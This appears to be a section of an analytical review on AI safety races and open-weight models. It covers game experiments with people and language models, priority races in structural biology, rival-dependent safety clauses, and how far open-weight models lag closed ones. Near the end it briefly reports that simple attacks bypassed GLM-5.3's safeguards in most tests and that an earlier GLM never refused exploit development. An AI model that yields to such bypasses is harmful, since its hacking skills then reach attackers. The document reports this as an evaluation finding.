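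The opponent's last move mattered more. If a participant has just played Safe and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option, the paper's main estimate is that the chance of playing Unsafe rises from 50 to 65 percent when the opponent has just played Unsafe. In another analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, the estimated effect falls by about half and is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from reckless people who happened to be paired together.

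The evidence on race position, which the paper's title refers to, is thinner. If both players had just played Safe, being one step behind instead of level raised the chance of an Unsafe choice from 50 to about 57 percent. This effect is barely significant at the 5 percent level, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each participant's first move. Participants who had just played Unsafe were slightly less likely to play it again if they were behind. In the analyses that assume position has the same effect in every situation, participants who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference is not significant. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned any of these analyses in advance.

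Players who were behind also had a reason to choose Unsafe that was unrelated to catching up. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could earn more in every round by playing Unsafe. The experiment is a poor test of whether followers gamble, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues, because a follower with no chance of winning or tying risks nothing. It also cannot test whether followers give up, because players save nothing by dropping out.

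Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model with an added strategy that starts Unsafe and then copies the opponent. When better-paid strategies spread strongly, the model predicts that players almost always choose Unsafe at 10 and 60 percent and almost never at 90 percent. People's actual choices were very different, and the model comes close to them only if success has a weak influence on which strategies players copy and players often switch strategy at random.

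The experiment is still useful evidence about the assumption, made in many race models, that developers respond smoothly to the size of a risk. Participants responded weakly even to a large change in a risk that fell on them alone. The experiment is weaker evidence about how a company would treat a disaster that also harmed everyone else. The stakes were a few pounds, and a company's decision involves managers, lawyers and safety staff.

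### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race against copies of themselves, and compared them with the human participants. The table below shows how often each played Unsafe in the first five rounds. The last column shows the share of predictive weight that the opponent's last move carries in a statistical model of the player's next choice. Each kind of player has a separate statistical model, which uses five facts, such as the size of the gap and the maximum risk.

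| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Weight of the opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average almost exactly, but its choices depended little on what its opponent did. The figure for Claude Opus 5 overstates how much the model responded to its opponent. The model played Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent. Its opponent was a copy that did the same, so the opponent's last move mostly reflected the maximum risk. Of all the players, Claude Opus 5 came closest to the choices that would earn both sides the most at those two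 risk levels.

People also differed much more from each other than copies of a model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play. All 11 appeared among the human participants, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into only three, all mostly Safe. If companies all relied on one model for such decisions, they could therefore behave more uniformly than companies run by people.

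Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, but only with the two small OpenAI models. The share of Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of companies. The last two columns of the next table show what each company earns in a round when all make the same choice. These earnings also change with the number of companies.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe | Round payoff if all are Safe | Round payoff if all are Unsafe |
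|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The companies split a total revenue of 4 in each round, however many there are, so each gets less in a larger race. If all the companies in a five-company race choose safety, they lose money in every round. A change in behavior could come from the extra rivals, the lower payoffs or the longer instructions, so Pham and colleagues do not call it an effect of group size. The study also had no matching two-player race, and it ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. It therefore does not settle whether more competitors make players more or less careful.

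Race position mattered for one of these two models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, while GPT-5.4-nano did so 84 and 87 percent of the time. Instructions had a far larger effect. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as cautious or bold, the rate of Unsafe choices differed by 50 to 98 percentage points between the most cautious and the boldest descriptions, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk preference had barely predicted choices.

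A language model can also produce sensible-looking moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and an expected payoff only 17 percent. They did not give this quiz to the seven models in the comparison, so the results are a reason for caution about those models but do not measure their understanding.

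These races are better evidence about language models than about AI companies, because they cannot show how a board of directors would decide. They suggest that if a company let a model decide when to skip a safety step, the result would depend heavily on which model it chose and how it described the job. The findings may not carry over to newer models or different instructions.

### Scientists who race to publish

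Outside the laboratory, care is hard to measure. Companies rarely reveal how many precautions they skipped, and a product may work even if its developer took risks. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is an exception. Scientists deposit the structures they solve in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data and records when the scientists collected the data and deposited the structure.

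In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to ask whether competition makes science faster and worse. They studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. To estimate how important a structure looked before anyone had solved it, they predicted its citations from facts such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed the protein. Important structures should attract more teams, and a team that fears a rival should publish sooner.

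The data fit this account. Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. About 6 percent of the less important structures ended in a race between two teams, and the more important ones were about 4 percentage points more likely to do so. Scientists finished the more important structures about two and a half months sooner, but their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a drop that would take an average structure down to roughly the 24th percentile.

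Adjusting for the size of the molecule, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. When Hill and Stein compared structures solved by the same lead scientist, the more important ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, so the difference in quality does not come only from careless scientists choosing important projects. The difference in speed was no longer significant in this comparison.

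The strongest test uses a comparison group of scientists who have less to gain from being first. Publicly funded structural genomics groups aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other teams. Both produced work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but the other teams' work was worse on important ones. Using the genomics groups as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations and saves more than four months. They consider these estimates cautious because the genomics groups may feel some competitive pressure too.

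Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several sciences, in which they randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This supports the same explanation, though the survey recorded only what people said they would do.

Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lose a race to publish first receive 21 percent fewer citations, so they keep most of the reward. If scientists cut corners for a prize of that size, AI developers would probably do so even without a winner-take-all contest.

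Two differences limit the comparison with AI. Teams of biologists usually can't see each other's progress, so they resemble developers who have to guess a rival's position more than companies that publish benchmark scores. Mistakes in biology were also fixable. Other scientists eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at an estimated total cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. This wasted a lot of money but was not a disaster, and scientists might be more careful if an error could harm them or the public. The study also cannot separate the effect of the number of rivals from the effect of how close they are, because it infers competition from the importance of the project.

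### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some AI companies have written down how they may respond to a less careful competitor. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models, OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

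Anthropic included a similar provision in the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the existing danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Both companies revise these policies often, so later versions may differ.

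The reasoning resembles Tan's, in which a developer's decision does not depend on a disaster that a rival will risk anyway. In the experiments' terms, a company with such a clause starts Safe and may, but need not, respond to an Unsafe move. OpenAI's last condition limits that response. If two companies both kept to it, they could not push each other's safety levels down, since neither could fall below the other. But a third company with no such rule could lead both to lower their safety to just above its own level, much as the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone in Polborn's model.

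A clause of this kind records what a company permits itself to do. To learn whether competition lowers safeguards, researchers would need cases where a company weakened a protection after a rival's release, and evidence that it would otherwise have kept it. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, which would make these cases easier to find.

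## What open release changes inside the models

Developers choose how much of their work to publish as well as how careful to be, and publishing changes several parts of a race model. Rivals that could not otherwise compete can build on the published work, and the gaps between developers shrink. Winning is worth less if everyone can soon use something similar. People outside the race can also misuse the published system or make it safer.

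### More developers, closer together

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that if developers released source code and published algorithms and ideas as promptly as possible, the final stage of a race to superintelligent AI would be more closely contested. If all developers had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them could work near the frontier.

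A leader in such a race may be unable to pause. Suppose part of the work of controlling an AI takes six months and can begin only when the AI is otherwise finished. A leader that is eight months ahead can do this work and still launch first. If openness has cut that lead to three months, the leader must either skip the work or let a less careful rival overtake it. A leader with no time to spare also cannot use a safety method that weakens its system without falling behind. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

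The Armstrong model gives the same result through the rule s = Δ/e. If e = 1, the leader's capability is 1.6 and the follower's is 1.2, the leader chooses s = 0.4. If the leader publishes enough to bring the follower up to 1.5, it chooses s = 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises from 60 to 90 percent. If the follower publishes instead, and its work lifts a third developer from 0.7 to 1.2 without adding to the leader's capability, the gap between leader and follower is still 0.4 and the leader's safety does not change.

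Openness also lets more developers compete. According to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, open models substantially lower barriers to entry. Bostrom argues that a large enough pool of competitors will probably include at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of being that reckless, the chance of at least one reckless developer is 14 percent among three, 40 percent among ten and 64 percent among twenty. In Polborn's model, extra rivals otherwise make developers more cautious, but the loosest limits set the risk for everyone, so one reckless newcomer outweighs that added caution.

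A narrower gap is harmful in some models but not all. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader on the safety threshold waits for its rival only if its lead is below about 0.29. With a lead of 0.4 it races forever, but if publication cuts the lead to 0.2, it can wait. The follower must then be willing to pace once it has caught up, and Bostrom expects at least one close rival to be unwilling.

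In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile follower that was too weak to gamble may start gambling if published work makes its version of the technology more effective but no safer. In the earlier example with e = 0.9, that raises the risk from 7.8 to 40.7 percent. The leader also loses a bargaining tool by publishing. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader hands over discoveries in exchange for restraint, but a follower that can download them has no reason to give anything in return.

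### When every finding is shared

Gan reaches a much more hopeful result for an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes each capability finding at once. All labs then work from one shared frontier. Its speed depends on z, the average share of computing power that the labs put into research. Every lab finishes the takeoff period on the same date, T(z), and the industry's cumulative hazard is H(z). Each lab's payoff is

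exp(−H(z)) × exp(−rT(z)) × (B + Π/n),

where r is the monthly discount rate, B is the business that every lab keeps and Π is the prize. The three factors are the chance of survival, the discount for waiting, and the lab's expected stake if it survives.

When each lab has its own frontier, a lab that hurries improves its chance of winning Π. Under open release, that chance is 1/n whatever the lab does, because any finding that brings one lab closer to the end brings the others just as close.

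Sharing also removes the hazard externality. With separate frontiers, a racing lab that delays its frontier by a month lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by 2.75 percentage points but loses 2.75 percent of its stake, so it has no reason to slow down. With a shared frontier, the same cut in research delays everyone by a third of a month. The hazard still falls by 2.75 points, but the lab loses only a third of a month's discounting, or 0.08 percent. The labs therefore slow down until another month of delay would reduce the hazard by only 0.25 points, the same point at which a common rule would stop.

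| Three labs in Gan's scenario | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings private, labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Findings private, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Every finding published at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The result determines only the average amount of research per lab, so one lab could do it all while the other two did none. Gan also does not consider whether labs would choose to publish. A lab that kept its findings secret while its rivals published would again have a private reason to hurry.

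The same reasoning partly carries over to Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm may gain by racing in secret because it profits from its lead. If each firm had to publish whatever it deployed, and its rival could deploy a copy immediately, neither would have a lead to profit from. Racing would then earn 0.345, less than the 0.400 from pacing, so pacing would be stable however long firms kept their work secret before deployment. But mutual racing would remain an equilibrium, because the more advanced firm sets the danger in this model and a firm that slowed down alone would change nothing. In Gan's model, by contrast, every lab's research moves the shared frontier, so any lab that holds back slows it.

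### Delay, private research and foreign rivals

Gan names three ways real releases fall short of the ideal. The releases are delayed, labs keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals.

A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does. In Gan's scenario, decisiveness (κ) is 0.075 per month, so a lab that is h months ahead of two level rivals wins the prize with probability

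exp(0.075h) / (exp(0.075h) + 2).

The last column below gives the largest immediate chance of disaster that a lab would accept in exchange for the head start. It is calculated from Gan's payoffs, assuming a prize of three times B and no discounting.

| Head start | Chance of the prize | Risk the lab would accept for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 0% |
| 3 months | 38.5% | 7% |
| 6 months | 44.0% | 14% |
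| 12 months | 55.2% | 25% |

Even a short delay therefore restores much of the incentive to hurry.

Private research has a similar effect. Gan does not solve the cases between full secrecy and full publication, but the same equations cover them if each lab's progress depends partly on the shared findings and partly on its own. The threshold that a month of delay has to meet then falls linearly from 8.25 percent when labs publish nothing to 0.25 percent when they publish everything. Labs would have to share about 41 percent of their findings to bring the risk down from 75 to 53 percent, 69 percent to bring it down to 33 percent, and 94 percent to bring it down to 12 percent. On this assumption, partial openness reduces the risk roughly in proportion to how much labs share.

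Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the calculation. A foreign developer that used everyone's findings and published none of its own would know more than any of the labs that publish, giving those labs a reason to race against it. Gan notes that publishing only within one country would also require some limit on foreign access.

Published weights give rivals much less than published findings do, because they come without the methods needed to build the next model. Companies also tend to hold back their best systems. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, OpenAI approved the release of its open-weight model GPT-OSS partly because the model was behind the closed frontier, and the company released the stronger, closed GPT-5 two days later. Each lab still has its own frontier after such a release, so Gan's result does not apply. The release affects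 the race mainly by changing what the leader can earn.

### A smaller prize

In the online essay *how do open ai models affect incentive to race*, one company sells a closed model while a free open model is available. Customers pay only for the difference in quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the open model is worth 60 a day to a customer, the closed model is worth 100, and an upgrade would be worth 110. The company earns 40 a day from each customer now and would earn 50 after upgrading.

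Suppose an upgrade would raise the value of a company's model from 100 to 110, and the company earns the difference between that value and the open model's. The upgrade adds 10 to its earnings as long as the open model stays below 100. If the open model is about to improve to 105, the upgrade adds only 5 from then on, because the company would earn nothing without it and 5 with it. The essay concludes that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged.

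That conclusion leaves out the risk of disaster. A company earning 40 that could earn 50 with an upgrade would accept at most a 20 percent chance of losing everything to get it. If the open model were worth 90, the company would earn 10 and could earn 20 with the upgrade, so it would accept up to a 50 percent chance. The upgrade adds 10 in both cases, but the company has less to lose when the open model is worth more.

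Gan's model separates the two effects. If open models cut the prize for leading from 3B to B, the labs put 8 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50, and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. If open models instead halve B and leave the prize unchanged, the threshold for slowing down rises to 10.75 percent, the labs race at full speed and the risk rises to 81 percent. If both shrink in the same proportion, nothing changes. An open model that trails the frontier by a few months probably competes more with a company's older, cheaper products than with its newest one, which would raise the risk.

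Opening a model reduces the publisher's revenue too. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a developer whose model counts as open gives up its share of the revenue and receives only a gain in reputation, which grows with the model's performance. Real publishers can still earn revenue from open models. Alibaba, for example, charges companies to run its open Qwen models on its cloud service, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

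Xu and colleagues model a developer that chooses a fee and a degree of openness before a competitor arrives. Its customer is a company that builds products on the model and gets better at using it over time. If this experience is valuable enough, the developer charges a low fee and publishes only part of its work, so that the customer builds up experience and stays. A law requiring full openness would make it too easy for the customer to leave. The developer would then expect to earn less later, so it would charge a higher fee at the start.

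Commenters on the online essay objected that governments do not race for revenue. A government that had stopped trying to catch up might start spending heavily once its researchers could learn from a nearly state-of-the-art open model. Free models also do not make winning less valuable to a government that believes the first country to gain a large enough lead will dominate the others.

### Whether the prize shrinks faster than the lead

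In the Armstrong model, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its capability lead and e is enmity, meaning how much worse off a team is if a rival wins. Publication can reduce Δ by helping followers catch up, but it can also reduce e, because a loser that can use the winner's technology loses less. Safety rises only if e falls by a larger proportion than Δ.

| Effect of openness | Gap Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety |
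|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Halves the gap | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Halves both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Halves the gap and cuts enmity by three-quarters | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Halves enmity | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Bostrom recognizes both effects. A commitment to openness could encourage cooperation, because developers that expect to share fully in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. On balance, Bostrom still expects a closer race to make AI harder to control. Openness in the early years might do little harm, because the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered, and a developer could stop being open later. But a developer that keeps that option has not committed itself to sharing the benefits.

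Gan's ideal case seems to contradict the table, because the labs have no capability gap and yet are at their most careful. In the Armstrong model, a developer keeps the speed it gains by hurrying, so two equal developers with any enmity between them take no precautions. In Gan's ideal case, rivals immediately gain the same speed. Openness therefore makes hurrying more tempting if it only evens out the starting positions, but removes the temptation if it also shares the results of hurrying. In Bostrom's scenario, the winner may be the group that adds one last insight to a shared body of ideas. This is the more dangerous kind of openness if the group can act on that insight before others learn of it.

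The outcome also depends on who publishes. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model a race in which each developer chooses to be open, closed or partly open, and wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible. An open developer gains from outside contributors, but its rivals learn from its work. Suppose the leader is at 10, the follower is at 6, and either would gain 1 from outside contributors by publishing. Suppose also that the leader would learn 0.3 from the follower's work, while the follower would learn 3 from the leader's. The follower publishes, because that cuts its deficit from 4 to 3.3, but the leader does not, because publishing would cut its lead from 4 to 2.

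*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) finds that a developer whose model is better than the alternative will still open it if the advantage is modest, but will keep it closed above a critical level of quality. Developers therefore have the least reason to open the models whose release would narrow the race most.

Under the Δ/e rule, a release by a follower is more favorable than one by the leader because it can make winning less valuable without bringing anyone closer to the leader. However, it also moves developers who were further behind into the position where Stafford and colleagues expect hostile followers to gamble.

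These models of open and closed developers predict who will publish, but not how careful they will be. Mladenovic and colleagues do not model a safety choice and measure social welfare by total scientific progress, while Xu and colleagues study prices, adaptation and profits. Nobody has yet combined a choice of openness with a choice of safety in a way that would settle whether open release shrinks the prize or the lead faster.

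### Who can cause a disaster

In the Armstrong model, only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption fails once the winner publishes its weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the system and remove its safeguards. In Polborn's model, the least cautious user would then determine the risk, even if every developer were careful. If accidents happen independently, each additional operator adds a little more risk.

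*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four ways of releasing an existing model: keeping access under the developer's control, giving it to selected defenders before the public, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing the weights with almost no safeguards. If the developer withholds the model, other people can still steal it, copy its behavior or wait for a similar one. In Commey's baseline, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after about 1.43 years.

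After a model has been withheld for one year, skilled attackers have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute, and defenders have a 50 percent chance. Publishing the model at the start would have raised both to 100 percent, a gain of 39 points for skilled attackers and 50 for defenders. Casual attackers would gain nearly 100 points because they have almost no other way to get such a model. Safeguards in the published weights may still deter them, but Commey assumes that skilled attackers can remove those safeguards.

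Giving defenders the model first helps only if they put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need three months on average and the public release comes after six, they have a 74 percent chance of being in time under Commey's assumptions.

Each of the four policies is best for some input values, and how often each is best depends strongly on the ranges Commey allows. The model starts after the developer has finished its AI, so it cannot show whether the prospect of open release would have made the developer hurry.

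### Who does the safety work

Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else. Developers get more objective feedback on an AI's capabilities than on its safety, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety, and outside critics may help most there. Outsiders may also care more about safety, since they do not profit from speed. But safety research is already fairly open, so Bostrom thinks more openness across the whole field could speed up capability research more than safety research. Developers that build on the same published code could also inherit the same flaw.

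In Gan's model, sharing safety findings would have the same effect as making safety research more productive, which lowers the risk even though the labs speed up in response. Labs could share these findings without publishing anything about capabilities, so sharing them would not narrow the gap between leader and follower.

An open developer may have less reason to do safety work itself. In Tsoy's model, the provider earns a return on safety training only through its fees. Without fees or liability for accidents, it would do only the safety training it needed for other reasons, and each business would have to do its own. Tsoy does not model open release, and a provider that worried about its reputation would do more.

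## Where today's open-weight developers fit in the models

At the start of December 2026, the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. By one measure, it was about three months behind the best closed models. The gap's effect on safety depends on which race model fits, and on whether a company like Moonshot could finish first or can only sell a similar product for less.

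### How far behind they are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models from different years. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

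Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's estimates, some for overall capability and some for single skills such as hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own evaluations. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the Chinese company's model about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer lag for another Chinese model.

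| Open-weight model or period | Measured by | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Raschka | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Raschka | 4.3 |
| Average, October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 |
| Average, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Raschka | 3.1 |
| GLM-5.3, hacking only, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 |
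| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Raschka | 2.1 |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Raschka | 5.7 |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test, even for a single model. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind on hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis and got 3.4 months. Z.ai claimed that on coding the model fell between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and its successor. But on a software test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Public scores therefore probably make followers look closer than they are.

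The lag also varies by skill. In the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat all five closed models on DeepSWE, a public coding test. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, it scored 13.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. That large gap in points does not necessarily mean a long lag in time, because GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026, scored only 7.3 on the same tasks.

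These figures compare public models. A closed lab may have reached a given score months before it released anything, so the leader's true lead is probably longer.

The gap has shown no clear trend since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open models were six to ten months behind on hacking at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder, and four to seven months behind by August 2026, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). But Epoch AI's overall average rose from three months to four. The 17-benchmark analysis found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1, whereas Raschka's figure for that model is one of his longer estimates. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, and notes that the gap resets with every release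 cycle.

### Who they are and how they follow

The number of open-weight developers depends on how close a developer must be to count. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models, shows one model from each of 11 developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with a score of 46. Models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, the American company Thinking Machines, the electronics maker Xiaomi, and InclusionAI, part of China's Ant Group, score between 30 and 33. Mistral, from France, scores 26. Alibaba, Nvidia, the American start-up Reflection and Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models score between 14 and 20. Amazon and Meta also publish weights, which brings the total to 13. But on Raschka's measure, only Moonshot is about three months behind, and Amazon is about six.

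Computing power seems to be the main limit on most open-weight developers. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. It estimates about 11 times as many for GPT-5 and 86 times as many for Grok 4, two closed models from the previous summer, though it marks both estimates as speculative. All three models score similarly on its capability index. So a developer can match a six-month-old closed model with a small fraction of the computing power, but it may need far more to get past the frontier. Money is short too, with CAISI putting Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud companies, is short of neither and is still about six months behind, so computing power cannot be the only obstacle.

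Followers can catch up by doing their own training. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving its existing K3 model much more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 13 to 67 percent in about three months (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Bengio and colleagues had already observed that AI progress increasingly comes from this later stage of training, which lets a developer improve a model without building a new one from scratch.

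Followers can also use other developers' published methods and weights, or train on the outputs of a leader's model, which is called distillation. The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed American models by so much at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. How common distillation is remains unclear. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the data came from a rival's model.

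Whether a developer relies on its own training or on the leader's outputs matters for race models. If the leader stopped for a year, a developer that relied on its own training would keep improving and could pass it. A developer that relied on the leader's outputs would run out of new material and would probably stall below the leader.

### Treating them as contenders

The first case treats every open-weight developer as a contender, meaning that it might finish first. In the 2013 model with known capabilities, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is enmity, so no other competitor affects it. The model's unit of capability is the time a developer would save by dropping all its precautions, so applying the rule to real lags requires knowing that time in months. Nobody has measured it, so the next table assumes 12 months. The table also sets e to 1.

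| Closed runner-up is behind by | Best open-weight developer is behind by | Leader's safety | Leader's safety without the open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 months | 1 month | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 9 months | 4 months | 0.33 | 0.75 |

In the top row, the open-weight developer makes no difference, and adding ten more like it wouldn't either. That row is closest to the situation in July 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 three points behind. But the order can change quickly. Franzen reports that in October, K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same company's index.

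Open-weight developers would matter more if the closed labs agreed to slow down together. Suppose that in the top row all the closed labs sign a binding agreement and act as one developer. Their nearest rival is then the open-weight developer, four months behind, so the model's safety level rises from 0.17 to 0.33. To raise it further, the agreement would have to include the open-weight developer too.

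If no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own, a weak contender affects safety as much as a strong one. With e = 0.5 and a capability range of 2, four closed labs all take full precautions, and the chance of disaster is zero. Adding Moonshot lowers safety to 0.8 and raises the chance of disaster to 20 percent. Adding the five developers that score just below Moonshot as well lowers safety to 0.4 and raises the chance to 60 percent. But this case assumes that all ten are equally likely to win, which is hard to believe given their public test scores.

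When firms divide a fixed pool of resources, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the size of each newcomer also matters. In the earlier hypothetical race based on that model, the chance of disaster is 42.9 percent with four equal firms. Adding a fifth firm of the same size raises it to 44.4 percent. Adding a fifth firm with a tenth of the others' computing power, roughly the ratio between Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, raises it only to 43.3 percent. Adding six firms of that smaller size raises it to 44.8 percent. These figures hold only if the newcomers take computing power away from the existing firms.

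In Polborn's model, the developer with the loosest limits sets the risk for everyone. The nearest current example is Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI reached a similar judgment about the previous version of GLM, which never refused in ten tests of exploit development.

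Moonshot was more careful. According to Maier, it measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working exploits and reduced that ability before publishing the weights. In Polborn's model, this would not lower the risk, because attackers could use GLM-5.3 instead.

The example departs from Polborn's model in two ways. In the model, the other developers loosen their limits to match the most careless one, but Anthropic's own tests suggest that Anthropic had not loosened its limits. The model also assumes that all developers are working on the same dangerous technology at the same time. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 has the hacking skills that closed models had six to seven months earlier. A careless follower can therefore determine the risk from dangers that half-year-old systems can already cause, but it cannot be the first to set off a danger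 that only the newest systems pose.

### Contenders and imitators

An open-weight developer with no chance of winning the race can also affect it as an imitator, by soon offering something close to the leader's product. This shortens the time in which the leader earns money from being ahead. A company can be both a contender and an imitator.

Open-weight developers are already putting pressure on prices. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios reported that its low price raised questions about how long American labs could charge so much for the best models (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). K3 cost $0.94 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that almost nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but that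 K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Some of the price pressure also comes from closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.04 per task and scored higher than K3.

Most race models leave out imitators because developers receive a payoff only once, at the end, so a developer can affect its rivals only through its chance of winning or of causing a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose profit as a rival advances, but they do not pay for safety work. In Gan's model, labs earn money from customers as well as competing for a prize, but the amount customers pay does not depend on how far ahead a lab is.

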